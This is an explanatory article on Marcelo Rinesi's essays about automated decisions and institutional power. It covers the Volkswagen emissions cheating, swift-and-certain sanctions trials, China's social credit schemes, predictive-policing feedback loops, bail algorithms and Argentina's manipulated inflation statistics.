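# Marcelo Rinesi on algorithmic decision-making and institutional power

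## Who is Marcelo Rinesi, and what has he written about automated decisions?

Marcelo Rinesi is a mathematician, software consultant and writer who made his career in Buenos Aires and now describes himself as an AI architect. In short essays, most of them for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, he has written about what happens when states and companies hand decisions about people to software. His first main claim is that automated decisions give power to whoever runs the software, because it can monitor and respond to each person separately, quickly and at low cost. His second is that governments also gain power when they corrupt measurement or give it up, since citizens then cannot judge what their government has done. Rinesi knows that the two claims are in tension.

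The fullest account of his early career is an old, undated biography, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Marcelo Rinesi*. When it was written, he taught mathematics at the Universidad de Buenos Aires and belonged to a research group there that built mathematical tools for studying financial markets. He also worked in corporate computing. He led website and intranet projects, advised on communication systems for Citibank and Telefónica de Argentina, and helped bring open-source software to north-east Argentina. He also wrote journalism for *Wired* and *The Straits Times*, among others. The biography lists him as joint Assistant Director of the IEET and of the World Transhumanist Association, which promotes the use of technology to extend human abilities.

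HuffPost still listed Rinesi as assistant director in September 2015. The IEET leadership page lists him as Chief Technology Officer and former Assistant Director, and describes him as a freelance data intelligence analyst and the author of two books of science fiction, *The Ontociders* and *The Fatou Entries*. That page is some years old, since it describes the institute's managing director, Steven Umbrello, as still working on his doctorate, while IEET's *2024 Progress Report & 2025 Plans* (2024) calls him Dr. Umbrello. The page is therefore good evidence that Rinesi held the technology post, but weaker evidence that he still does.

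The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded the IEET in 2004. The IEET calls its outlook "technoprogressive", meaning that technological progress can make people freer and happier provided that the technologies are safe and everyone gets a fair share of them. It opposes both the "bioconservatives" who want to forbid human enhancement and the enthusiasts who reject regulation. Rinesi's essays fit this outlook well, though not everyone who writes for the institute has to share it. He builds data systems for a living, and his complaint is about who controls such systems and for what purpose, though he never proposes doing without them.

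### The essays

Three essays bear directly on automated decisions and the power of institutions.

- September 2015: Rinesi, in *A world of unethical objects is upon us*, argues from the Volkswagen emissions fraud that companies will program their products to deceive inspectors.
- 31 January 2017: Rinesi (2017), in *The new (and very old) political responsibility of data scientists*, tells what he calls "our profession" to resist biased data and to defend honest measurement as well.
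- 16 October 2017: Rinesi (2017), in *Any sufficiently advanced totalitarianism is indistinguishable from Facebook*, argues that a digitized state could steer behaviour with small, fast and certain rewards and penalties.

The 2015 essay has had two titles. The one above comes from the P2P Foundation's blog, which republished the full text. According to the credit in Boing Boing's *Internet of Things That Lie* (2015), the essay had a longer title at the IEET, which described "a vague dread of a malicious world" as the price of connected devices.

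### A loan application, step by step

Rinesi has no fixed name for the software he worries about. A common term is "algorithmic decision system", which means software that uses data about people to make or heavily shape decisions about them, such as whether to approve a loan.

A loan applicant fills in a form, and the lender adds other data it holds or can buy, such as past repayments, existing debts and perhaps a record of how the applicant uses a phone. A model, which is a formula that the lender or its supplier has fitted to the histories of earlier borrowers, turns all this into a score. The score might be, for example, the estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay. In that case, the software approves the loan if the score is below a threshold the lender has already set and refuses it if the score is above, without an employee having to look at the file.

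Some invented figures show where a threshold might come from. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $9,000 on one that is not. If the probability of default is p, the lender's expected profit is (1 − p) × 1,000 − p × 9,000, which is above zero only when p is below 10%. An applicant with a score of 12% would cost the lender $200 on average, so the software refuses the loan. Yet if the scores are accurate, 88 out of every 100 applicants like this one would have repaid. The lender's calculation is correct, but it leaves out the harm to those 88 people because the lender does not bear it.

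The lender therefore makes three choices before anyone applies. It chooses the data, including whether phone records count. It chooses the goal, and a model that predicts default will rank people differently from one that predicts profit, since a customer who keeps paying late fees may be more profitable than one who pays on time. The lender also chooses the threshold. If it buys the model from a supplier, the supplier's staff may make some of these choices, but someone at one of the two companies still makes each one. The applicant has no say in them beyond deciding whether to apply.

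This is a small case of institutional power, the ability of a state, company or other organisation to change what people do or can get. The lender can withhold money, but it can also change how people behave without refusing anyone. Once borrowers suspect that phone habits affect their interest rate, some will change those habits. The worry is older than machine learning. *Data Access and AI Explainability*, a 2025 Cambridge University Press book, opens with a remark from a 1973 US government report that it was becoming much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect them.

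A decision is opaque when the person affected, or an outsider, cannot find out how an organisation reached it. A lender, for example, may keep a simple formula secret, or it may publish a model so complicated that nobody can say which of several thousand inputs led to a particular refusal. The applicant cannot learn the reason in either case, but the remedies differ. A disclosure rule would deal with the secret formula but would do little about the complicated model.

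Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, and that someone else can make them correct it or pay compensation. Opacity makes this harder, since it is difficult to contest a reason one has never heard. But transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, since a lender might publish its entire model and still owe nothing to an applicant it wrongly refused. A lender can also be held accountable for decisions made by a secret model if a regulator has the power to inspect it and order compensation. *Data Access and AI Explainability* uses almost the same loan example, asking whether a borrower should be able to learn why an algorithmic lender raised a credit card rate on the basis of phone use.

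The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale described this problem before Rinesi did. *The Scored Society* (2014) describes how predictive algorithms rate people as credit risks, employees and tenants, and treats this as a matter of due process, the fair procedure that a person can demand before losing something important. Rinesi says little about procedure and a good deal about incentives: what an organisation stands to gain from such software, and why it would be hard to stop.

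### Products that cheat the inspector

The 2015 essay is his clearest treatment of opacity and accountability, although it is about cars. That September, Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel vehicles had software that could detect an emissions test. According to HuffPost, the cars may have emitted up to 40 times the legal level of pollutants.

Rinesi starts from the assumption, implicit in most regulation, that people can lie but objects cannot. Nobody relies on a driver's promise to wear a seat belt, but an engineer who measures a lamp's energy use can trust the reading. Software removes that assurance, because a manufacturer can program a product to behave differently during an official test. The product is working as intended, carrying out a strategy its makers designed around the regulator's likely moves, so Rinesi calls the difference "game-theoretical".

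Rinesi argues that the need to treat companies fairly makes cheating harder to prevent. A company has to know in advance what standard it must meet, so the regulator must define the test precisely, and engineers can then write code that recognises it. If the regulator changes the test, the company can send out a software update. He does not think it would help to make companies hand over their code, because they often cannot make sure that their own programs behave as intended, and an inspector would hardly do better. The gains from cheating are also large, and the punishment comes late. Judging from centuries of financial fraud, he expects firms to give in to temptation whatever happened to the last firm that got caught.

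The Volkswagen case supports the first half of this argument about as well as one case can. The engine software was not an algorithmic decision system, since it didn't make decisions about people, but the same trick would work in one. If a regulator tested lenders by sending them all the same file of made-up applications, a lender that recognised the file could score it by a gentler rule than it applied to real customers.

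The step about source code is weaker. It is very hard to show that a large program behaves properly in all circumstances, but an investigator who suspects fraud has the easier job of finding the part that checks whether a test is under way. HuffPost quotes Donald Robinson of the Free Software Foundation, who thought that users and researchers might have discovered the fraud years earlier if they had had the right to read the software in their cars.

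Boing Boing called the essay excellent but found a gap in it that supports the same conclusion. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act and similar laws in Europe punish people who break the digital locks on a device, even to find out what its software does. The regulator therefore has to face manufacturers without help from independent researchers, consumer groups or competitors. The US Environmental Protection Agency was partly to blame for this. In the summer of 2015 it opposed exemptions that would have let owners and mechanics tinker with vehicle software because, HuffPost reports, it feared they would use the access to cheat on emissions tests.

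Some of this opacity comes from legislation, which a legislature can repeal, whereas Rinesi presents it as something that comes with software and with the incentives of the companies that write it. Volkswagen was also caught: an engineer at West Virginia University's emissions research centre drew attention to the cars in May 2014, and the agency eventually acted. By measuring what a product does in ordinary use, outsiders can catch one that behaves well only under test, without reading any code. Rinesi's conclusion that cheating objects will be "hard to catch" still holds, but his suggestion that inspection is close to hopeless is probably wrong.

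Some readers found the essay too gloomy even at the time. In a commentary in Benton Institute's *The Internet of Things will be as corrupt as the companies*, a writer who had already criticized overpriced "smart" gadgets called Rinesi's view "downright dire by comparison", but still took it as a fair warning to regulators.

### Newsletters and fiction

Rinesi later published his blog as a free weekly newsletter on Substack. Reletter's *blog.rinesi.com*, an entry in a commercial newsletter directory, gives a total of 110 issues. The issues of 25 July and 1 August 2025 belong to a series called "Rising on arXiv", which lists ideas that have been becoming more popular on arXiv, the site where scientists post papers before journals publish them. He says he filters out most of the material on generative AI. Soon afterwards he moved the newsletter to a rival service, Beehiiv, "for reasons you either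 suspect or wouldn't care much about".

In 2017 Rinesi was writing political arguments addressed to his colleagues, and by mid-2025 he was sending out lists of research trends. The lists neither retract nor develop anything in the earlier essays, so this change in form doesn't show that he changed his mind.

The older preoccupation is easier to see in his fiction. His second newsletter, *Adversarial Metanoia*, offers very short science fiction stories, and his description of it touches on both opacity and concentrated wealth. He recommends it to readers who feel a "creeping terror of reactionary meanness empowered by the unexplainable thoughts of undead machines", and adds that these machines make money for people who cannot find anywhere to invest what they already have. Reletter lists 260 issues. In one recent story, "The Nine Trillion Parameters of God", a company uses content-generating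 models to establish "a more competitive god". He also gives away *Viral Fixpoint*, a collection of the stories from 2019 and 2020, as a DRM-free file.

Stories are not evidence about how institutions behave, and Rinesi's three essays contain less evidence than their confident tone suggests. Each essay is well under a thousand words, and none cites a study or reports a measurement. Rinesi typically describes a mechanism, offers a comparison (a social network, a secret police force, a history of fraud) and goes straight on to predict what will follow. In the 2015 essay, only the Volkswagen case is documented. Three other examples are invented: a self-driving car that slows down to let a more expensive model pass, an air conditioner that works less hard with a competitor's thermostat, and a television that offers Disney films when children are sitting in front of it. He presents the first two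 only as questions. The mechanisms may still be real, since a practitioner can notice how a thing works before anyone has measured it. But the October 2017 essay makes the largest claim of the three, and in it Rinesi names no present-day government that had built the system he describes.

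## How could software let a state steer everyday behaviour?

Rinesi starts the October 2017 essay by observing that people are more likely to cheat on their taxes than to walk barefoot into a bank. The penalty for cheating is much worse, but it would come late, if at all, while the embarrassment in the bank is certain and immediate. He argues that people care about how likely and how immediate a consequence is, as well as how bad it is.

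He thinks this makes Facebook addictive. Another minute on the site won't make anyone happy, but it reliably delivers a small, immediate dose of emotion. The company has enough material, and knows enough about each user, to keep doing this while showing them advertisements.

Governments have much less precise tools. In Rinesi's view, most of the laws that people respect reflect an agreement society had already reached. Where no such agreement exists, as with Argentina's restrictions on buying dollars, the state enforces the law late and only occasionally, so the law has little effect.

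A sufficiently digitized state could copy Facebook's method. It would notice an act as it happened and combine that with what every other part of the government knew about the person, from the local police officer to the grandparents' pharmacist. It would then work out what the person cares about and respond at once, perhaps with a fine, a report to an employer, a lower credit score, a notice to a child's school or some inconvenience for a relative. Small rewards for approved behaviour would work in the same way. Two people who did the same thing might get different penalties because they care about different things. Rinesi insists on this tailoring, and says generic "points" or "achievements" would not be enough.

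The East German secret police, the Stasi, tried to control people in this much detail with human labour. Rinesi says that the method scaled badly and that its economic and social costs were "ultimately suicidal". A state that relies on officers and informants needs about twice as many of them to watch twice as many people. Software doesn't have this problem, but Rinesi says the government must be willing to let it handle the "last mile", the final step at which a reward or penalty reaches a particular person. A camera can record an offence in a second, but the penalty is still slow if a clerk has to review the picture and post a letter.

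### What delay does to a threat

Rinesi gives no figures, so these are invented. Suppose the state fines 1% of offenders 1,000 each, 12 months after the offence. The expected fine is 1% of 1,000, or 10. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of impatience, multiplies a future cost by 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k measures how impatient the person is. If k is 0.25 a month, a 12-month delay gives 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter, so someone deciding whether to offend treats the expected fine as only 2.5. A certain and immediate fine of 10 counts in full. Someone who would gain 5 from the offence will therefore offend under the large, late fine but not under the small, immediate one, although offenders pay the same on average under both.

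The formula also shows why Rinesi calls this sensitivity to delay illogical. A year before the opportunity arises, the gain of 5 is 12 months away and weighs 1.25, while the expected fine is 24 months away and weighs 10/7, or about 1.43. The person therefore plans to obey the law, but breaks it when the opportunity comes.

The difference in this example comes entirely from delay. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 10, so certainty adds nothing unless people tend to treat a small chance as zero. They often do, but anyone who buys a lottery ticket gives a small chance too much weight. Rinesi's claim about certainty therefore needs separate evidence.

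### Trials of swift and certain punishment

A swift and certain sanction is a penalty, often small, that follows an act quickly and almost every time. The idea that this works better than severity goes back to Cesare Beccaria in 1764, according to Hawken and Kleiman (2009) in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*. They argue that crime attracts reckless and impulsive people, who respond better to a mild punishment that is likely and immediate than to a severe one that is unlikely and delayed. They also cite the political scientist James Q. Wilson's point that no parent threatens a child with a 50-50 chance of being grounded in nine months.

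Hawken and Kleiman evaluated HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement), a programme that Judge Steven Alm began in 2004 with three dozen offenders. Probation lets an offender stay out of prison on conditions such as not taking drugs. In practice, overworked officers let many violations pass, and then courts occasionally send someone to prison for months or years. Under HOPE, probationers took frequent random drug tests. Anyone who failed one went straight into custody, had a hearing two days later and typically spent a few days in jail. In a sample warning speech that Hawken and Kleiman reproduce, the judge tells probationers that they might miss a baby's first luau or a daughter's graduation. This is close to Rinesi's idea of finding out what each person cares about.

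In October 2007, the researchers randomly assigned 330 Honolulu probationers to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation, then followed both groups for a year. Probation officers had considered all 493 likely to fail.

| Outcome after one year | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments | 9% | 23% |
| Positive drug tests | 13% | 46% |
| Probationers rearrested | 21% | 47% |
| Probationers who had probation revoked | 7% | 15% |
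| Average days of incarceration imposed | 138 | 267 |

These effects are very large. As Rinesi would expect, Hawken and Kleiman also report that judges at first gave jail terms of different lengths, and grew more consistent after learning that longer terms did not reduce later violations.

The programme spread quickly, and by January 2015, 28 US states were using HOPE or something similar, according to the evaluation website Straight Talk on Evidence. *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie, Dawes and colleagues, 2016) then reported a larger trial, which randomly assigned just over 1,500 probationers at four US sites to HOPE or to ordinary probation. HOPE did not significantly reduce arrests, except for drug-related arrests at one site. Courts revoked probation sooner under HOPE at two sites and later at one.

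A trial with 400 high-risk probationers in Delaware also found little difference in arrests or incarceration, and Lattimore and colleagues note that the effects in Hawaii looked less dramatic after 76 months. Sloppy administration can't explain the failure, since evaluators rated the work at the four sites as very good to excellent. *The implementation of the honest opportunity probation with enforcement demonstration field experiment* (2020) describes a generally smooth introduction, with a culture clash at one site, and results that were null or even harmful.

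The theory may still hold, a possibility that *Behavioral Science Critique of HOPE* (2016) discusses. Arrests test it only indirectly, because HOPE swiftly punished failed drug tests and missed appointments, while most other crimes remained as hard to detect as before. A probationer might stop taking drugs before a test and go on stealing. So quick penalties may well change behaviour that the authorities constantly check, but there is little reason to think they make people more law-abiding in general. That narrow effect might be enough for the state Rinesi imagines, since it checks nearly everything. But HOPE's probationers faced jail, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how ordinary citizens would respond to a small fine.

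HOPE was also labour-intensive, a problem Rinesi associates with the Stasi. Someone had to test the probationers, serve the warrants and hold the hearings, and court staff in Hawaii complained of extra work. Software could reduce this work, but only for penalties it can impose. It can deduct a fine from a bank account, but it can't arrest anyone. HOPE also failed to reach some people. In the Hawaii trial, 30% of the HOPE probationers whose probation was revoked had never turned up for the initial warning.

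### Habit and self-control on social media

The Facebook half of the argument has better support. In a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults, reported in *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) temporarily paid some people to use social media less and gave some people a way to limit their own future use. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Those who were paid kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is a habit. Those who could set limits used it substantially less, which suggests that they had been using it more than they wanted to. As in the discounting example, a person plans one thing for next week and does another when next week arrives.

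In a 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that habit and poor self-control together account for about a third of participants' social media use. That is a lot, but people presumably wanted the other two-thirds. The brief also cites *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a March 2026 court decision that held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

The finding about habit may matter more to Rinesi's argument than the one about self-control. If a temporary payment changes behaviour after it ends, a government might not have to keep rewarding people. But the experiment didn't vary how quickly or reliably the platforms rewarded their users, so it can't show that speed and certainty keep them there. People also go to Facebook because they like some of what they find, whereas a state that mostly issues penalties gives its citizens a reason to hide from it.

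### How far has China gone?

China's social credit system is the closest thing to a real test of Rinesi's forecast. It is a collection of blacklists, records and scores, though Western journalists have often described it as a single score given to every citizen. The authorities have been expanding it under a national plan since 2014 to reward "trustworthy" conduct and punish the opposite.

No such score exists. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, found 56 local systems that score individuals, 55 in cities and one covering the province of Hainan. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, gives a figure of 19 cities, apparently because it includes only systems that combine rewards with punishments.

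The records behind the scores are also fragmented. Szwajnoch (2025), in *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance*, studied central and local documents and found no comprehensive files that could be used to profile individuals. Most records concern a person's conduct in a particular occupation. The city of Lishui, for example, requires applicants for cheap public housing to have had a clean record for five years, but its database probably has no automatic access to other regions' records on a migrant worker.

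Some of this fragmentation is deliberate. Knight (2025), in *Trust is good, control is better*, explains that the Communist Party divides authority among departments and localities to prevent rival interests from forming across them, and accepts some inefficiency as a result. Local officials compete with one another for promotion. Even when they want to cooperate, their technical and legal standards often don't match. The central government wants to change this, and a guideline described in the state magazine Beijing Review calls for one system with unified rules for everyone. Ten cities also agreed in 2022 to work towards recognising each other's scores.

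The degree of automation varies between cities. Xiamen updates scores in real time, and Hangzhou has a big data laboratory to refine its secret formula. Yiwu and Changde simply add and subtract points according to a published list. In Changde, a charitable donation earns 20 points and smoking where it is forbidden costs 30. Liu and Rona-Tas studied a city of one million people that they call "Meritown". The traffic police and banks supply data there, but staff of village and residential committees report everyday matters such as how people dispose of their rubbish, which is much closer to the Stasi's use of informants than to Facebook's automated tracking.

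There is even less sign of personalisation. People with high scores get parking discounts, cheaper heating or the right to borrow library books without a deposit, and many cities mention no penalty for a low score. In March 2025, central party and government offices confirmed that localities may use evaluations of individuals to guide rewards but not to impose sanctions. Such schemes rely on the generic points that Rinesi thought would not work. Meritown's rules single out certain groups, such as teachers, who lose 20 points for private tutoring, but neither Szwajnoch nor Chen and Grossklags describe software that chooses a different incentive for each resident.

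The researchers disagree about how much state control this involves. Chen and Grossklags find a high degree of state intervention, while Szwajnoch finds no major mechanism that would strengthen censorship or authoritarian control. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measure. Chen and Grossklags rate how the authorities designed the scores, including who drafted them and whether residents can opt out. Szwajnoch examines which measures officials actually use against individuals, which is the better test of Rinesi's forecast. But all of them rely mainly on public documents, so they would miss a system that the security services kept secret.

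### Why a government might keep the last mile

Rinesi's condition about the last mile is hard to meet. Chinese central agencies ordered a blacklist for people who spread rumours online, among other offences, but the internet regulator that would have had to run it, the Cyberspace Administration of China, never did. Szwajnoch suggests that a fixed list would have limited the regulator's freedom to decide whom to punish, when, and whether to tell the public. Detailed rules for punishing protesters are also missing, perhaps for the same reason. Rinesi treats certain punishment as purely a gain for the state, but it removes the option of overlooking an offence, which an authoritarian government may value more than efficiency.

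Bad data can also lead software to penalise innocent people. If it watched a million people and wrongly penalised one in a thousand of them each day, it would punish 1,000 innocent people daily, and anyone who keeps getting penalties for no reason learns little about how to behave. A hearing before each penalty would catch some mistakes, but the penalty would no longer be swift.

People also adapt to the rules. In Yiwu, a donation of 3,000 to 10,000 yuan earns two points and a larger one earns three, so a resident who only wants the points has no reason to give 9,000 rather than 3,000. In Meritown, 300 hours of volunteer work can cancel the penalty for abusing a family member. Chen and Grossklags think the technology makes cheating harder overall, but accept that publishing the scoring rules makes them easier to exploit. Secret rules avoid this problem, but people can hardly respond to an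 incentive they don't know about.

A state that bought software for steering everyday behaviour from private suppliers might also come to depend on them, since only they would fully understand how it worked. China provides little evidence on this. Some local plans called for more cooperation with big data companies, but Szwajnoch found no public sign of it beyond small schemes, such as one in Shenzhen against people who damage rental bicycles.

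These are good reasons to doubt that anyone has built the system in the essay, or will soon, but a fragmented and mostly manual system can still coerce people. Meritown gives every adult a score, and those in the lowest class face police monitoring. Its rules list 71 severe offences that immediately lower a person's class. Political offences are the largest group, at a quarter of the total, and two-thirds of them involve petitioning the local government, which is legal. Officials don't need a model of each resident's desires to make this work, since nearly everyone wants the police to leave them alone. They can also change the rules quickly. During the pandemic, they added a 10-point penalty for not wearing a mask.

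The measure that affects the most people is the Defaulters' List, which is for people who can pay what a court has ordered but don't. Courts have listed millions of people, who then face severe restrictions, mostly on what they can buy. The authorities have blacklisted only several dozen teachers nationwide for departing from the party line. The Defaulters' List works in nearly the opposite way to Rinesi's method, because its penalty is heavy and comes only after a court case.

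New rules follow the same pattern. Ni Runzhuo (倪润琢), in *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台* (2026), describes a blacklist that China's financial regulator began to operate on 1 October 2026, under which several agencies jointly penalise offences such as obtaining loans by fraud. The regulator must give notice and hear objections before it lists anyone, and a listed person who meets certain conditions can apply for removal after a year. This process is slower and fairer than anything in Rinesi's essay, but the record of an offence stays even after "credit repair", which only changes its status from unrepaired to repaired, as the state newspaper *Economic Daily* (经济日报) explained in *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026).

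## Why does he both distrust and defend government by data?

In January 2017, Rinesi told other data scientists that they had two jobs. One was to fight "over-reliance on algorithmic governance driven by biased data" and unethical commercial and political uses of personal information. The other was to defend data-driven governance, meaning public decisions based on systematic measurement and statistical models, as long as the people measuring did their honest best.

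He calls these jobs "unavoidably in tension". Someone who spends years showing that police records are unreliable also produces arguments that a government can use when it wants to ignore temperature records. Rinesi responds that objective measurement is difficult but possible. All data have measurement biases and unclear assumptions, but careful work still yields "usually a pretty good guess", which is better than picking a number to justify what one already wanted to do. If people deny that objective measurement is possible at all, he thinks the only kind of society left to them is "mystical authoritarianism".

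He describes deliberate tampering with data as "a lethal attack on democratic practices", because citizens can no longer evaluate what their government does. Voters can punish a government for inflation only if they know roughly how high it is, and they can't work out a national average from the prices they see in shops. A government that controls the figures can therefore influence how voters judge it, with no surveillance and hardly any software.

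### Patrols that confirm their own records

Rinesi's example of biased data is the records of "historically biased organizations", when used to predict behaviour. He doesn't name any, but police forces are an obvious case. Their records reflect where officers went and whom they stopped, as well as how much crime there was.

Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, with the same amount of crime. Last year the police recorded 60 offences in A and 40 in B, only because they spent 60% of their time in A. This year the department divides 100 patrols in proportion to recorded crime, so 60 go to A and 40 to B. If each patrol finds one offence, the new records are again 60 and 40. The forecast looks accurate, so the department repeats the split, and nothing in the records shows that the two districts have equal crime.

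Now suppose A really does have 20% more crime, so a patrol there finds 1.2 offences on average. A fair split would give A about 55% of the patrols. But the department assigns patrols by recorded offences, which depend partly on how many patrols it sent. If 60 patrols in A record 72 offences and 40 patrols in B record 40, A gets 64% of patrols the next year and 68% the year after. After ten years it gets 90%.

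Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). They imagine an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day the department draws a ball to decide where to send its officer, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. When the districts have equal crime, the long-run split of patrols is random, with odds that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. When crime rates differ, even if they are 10% and 11%, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol.

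That last result is less alarming than it sounds, because it can take a very long time. If the two districts start with equal records, recorded crime in the 11% district has to grow about 31-billion-fold, on the model's average path, before that district gets even 90% of the patrols. The loop runs much faster when crime rates are further apart or when the software stops using old records, as PredPol, then the best-known patrol software, did.

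In the model, as long as officers find crime at its true rate, feedback preserves an imaginary difference between districts and exaggerates a real one, but does not reverse it. The software therefore does not trap the police in a district that has little crime, as a common version of the story claims. If B in the example above had been the district with 20% more crime, the old mistake in the records would have been corrected within a few years, and B would then have received more than its share of patrols, reaching 58% in the fifth year. Real officers may not find crime at its true rate. If they search more people per hour in one district, they will find more crime there whatever the true rate is.

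Ensign and colleagues used data from Oakland, California, to see how large the effect might be. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled the data for an earlier simulation, which Lum summarized in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). The data combine police records of drug crime with estimates of drug use from public health surveys.

| Oakland district | Past recorded incidents | Estimated drug-use incidents per day |
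|---|---|---|
| Most recorded incidents | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

The police had recorded 87 times as many incidents in the top district as in the random one, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high. Patrols allocated by estimated use would spend 57% of their time in the top district if the other choice was the second district, and 61% if it was the random one. Ensign and colleagues ran a 1,000-day simulation of patrols 1,000 times, removing 1% of the balls in their urn model each day to imitate forgetting. When the software learned only from crimes officers found themselves, it eventually sent all the patrols to the top district.

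Reports from residents make a great difference because people can call the police from a district that has no patrols. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the top district 60% of patrols instead of 57% in one comparison, and 66% instead of 61% in the other. Those shares are too high, but they are far from runaway feedback. PredPol's own algorithm was less stable. Its predictions fluctuated wildly across 300 simulated one-year runs, and it still seemed prone to feedback when residents reported many of the incidents.

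Ensign and colleagues also found a simple fix. If officers go to a district 90% of the time, the department should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in the other district. The software then gets a fair sample, and in the simulations it settled around the right split without any change to its code. This fits Rinesi's position, because better statistics partly fix a problem that bad statistics caused. But the method still assumes that officers find crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues accept that it may fail where officers don't.

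### Is the software worse than people?

PredPol had a reasonable reply to the Oakland simulations. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company said it did not predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. It did cover car theft, which owners have good reason to report. The Markup (2021) points out that Lum and Isaac did not have PredPol's actual predictions. They showed what its published algorithm would do with data the company said it avoided.

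PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and, as The Markup reports, found that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This is some evidence that the program did not make matters worse, but not that the patrols were well placed, since the analysts may have been sending officers to the wrong places for years.

The same comparison with human judgment can favour the software. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether a model could improve on judges' decisions about whether defendants should await trial in jail or at home. They faced a version of the patrol problem, because defendants in jail cannot miss a court date and nobody knows what they would have done if released.

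The researchers got around this by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They could take the people a lenient judge had released, have the model choose the riskiest of them to jail until it had detained as many people as a strict judge would, and compare the results. Everyone the model left free had actually been released, so their behaviour afterwards was on record.

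In a policy simulation based on New York City cases, using the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that it could do this while reducing racial disparities. By "crime" they mainly mean failing to appear in court, which matters because attendance records depend much less than arrest records on where the police patrol.

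These gains are simulated. In real courts, judges often overrule an algorithm's recommendation, so introducing the software may not produce these gains. But the study makes it hard to treat human discretion as the safe option. Mullainathan, one of its co-authors, has argued elsewhere that the criminal justice system is inconsistent as well as mistaken, since different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and even one judge varies from day to day. If "over-reliance" on algorithms means relying on them more than their accuracy justifies, New York's bail courts may have made the bigger mistake by relying on them too little.

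### Licence plates and bank records

Rinesi also objects to the unethical use of accurate information, and the newest American police programmes fit this part of his complaint better. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a US Border Patrol programme that searches a large store of number-plate camera data, which the Associated Press revealed in 2025. The software labels vehicles "suspicious" because of their driving patterns and flags them for officers to pull over. Laperruque also cites an American Civil Liberties Union account of an officer stopping a woman in September 2025, during her road trip across several states. The officer told her that her driving pattern had been flagged.

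According to a 404 Media investigation quoted in Techdirt's September 2026 coverage of predictive policing, Border Patrol's predictive units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police. The police then stop drivers whom nobody suspects of any specific crime.

PredPol sent officers to a place, whereas this software picks out a person. Laperruque objects that the software supplies the suspicion itself, when the police are supposed to have evidence of wrongdoing before they act. Cleaning the data would not meet this objection, because the plate readings and bank records may already be accurate. Such a stop is also hard to contest, since a driver can dispute a claim that she was speeding but can hardly dispute that her route resembled other people's routes. Neither account measures how often the software is right, so the case against it rests on legal principle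 and a few known stops. As described, the programme also leaves the final step to a police officer, which makes it slower than anything in Rinesi's October essay.

### Argentina's missing inflation

Rinesi illustrates the duty to defend measurement with his own country, Argentina, where he says previous governments altered some national statistics and stopped collecting others. The best-known case began in January 2007, when Néstor Kirchner's government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. For the next several years, the institute reported inflation of roughly 7% to 11% a year, while most private estimates were above 20%.

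If an employer raised a worker's pay by 9% a year, in line with an official index, while prices rose by 23%, after six years she would have 68% more pesos but prices would be almost three and a half times as high. Her pay would buy about half of what it used to, although by the official index its buying power would not have changed. The low inflation figures also saved the government money directly, because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with official inflation. They made poverty look lower too, since a poverty line depends on prices. After 2013 the institute stopped publishing a poverty rate for some years.

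Economists outside the government produced their own inflation figures, which Rinesi says were much more widely believed than the official ones. He names Sebastián Campanario, an economist and journalist, as one of the first to do this. In 2011 the government fined private consultancies for publishing their estimates, so opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, began announcing an average of the estimates each month. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites in five Latin American countries between 2007 and 2011. His figures roughly matched official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina they were nearly three times the official rate.

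Cavallo's comparison shows what Rinesi means when he calls Argentina's official statistics "technically wrong" and says the critics were not just making a political complaint. The same method contradicted Argentina's figures but matched those of four other governments, including Venezuela's, which was not known for openness. The comparison is also an example of what Rinesi calls nowcasting, or inferring the present from whatever information is available. He expects data scientists to do more of this without being able to assume that official data are honest, and notes that finance has long used data-driven models to detect fraud.

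The International Monetary Fund took much longer. It censured Argentina in February 2013, its first censure of any member for inaccurate data, and lifted the censure in November 2016 after a new government had rebuilt the index. By then the distortion had lasted most of a decade. Argentines could see from independent figures that their government was misleading them, but the figures could not make it stop, and a pension or bond tied to the official index still paid the official rate.

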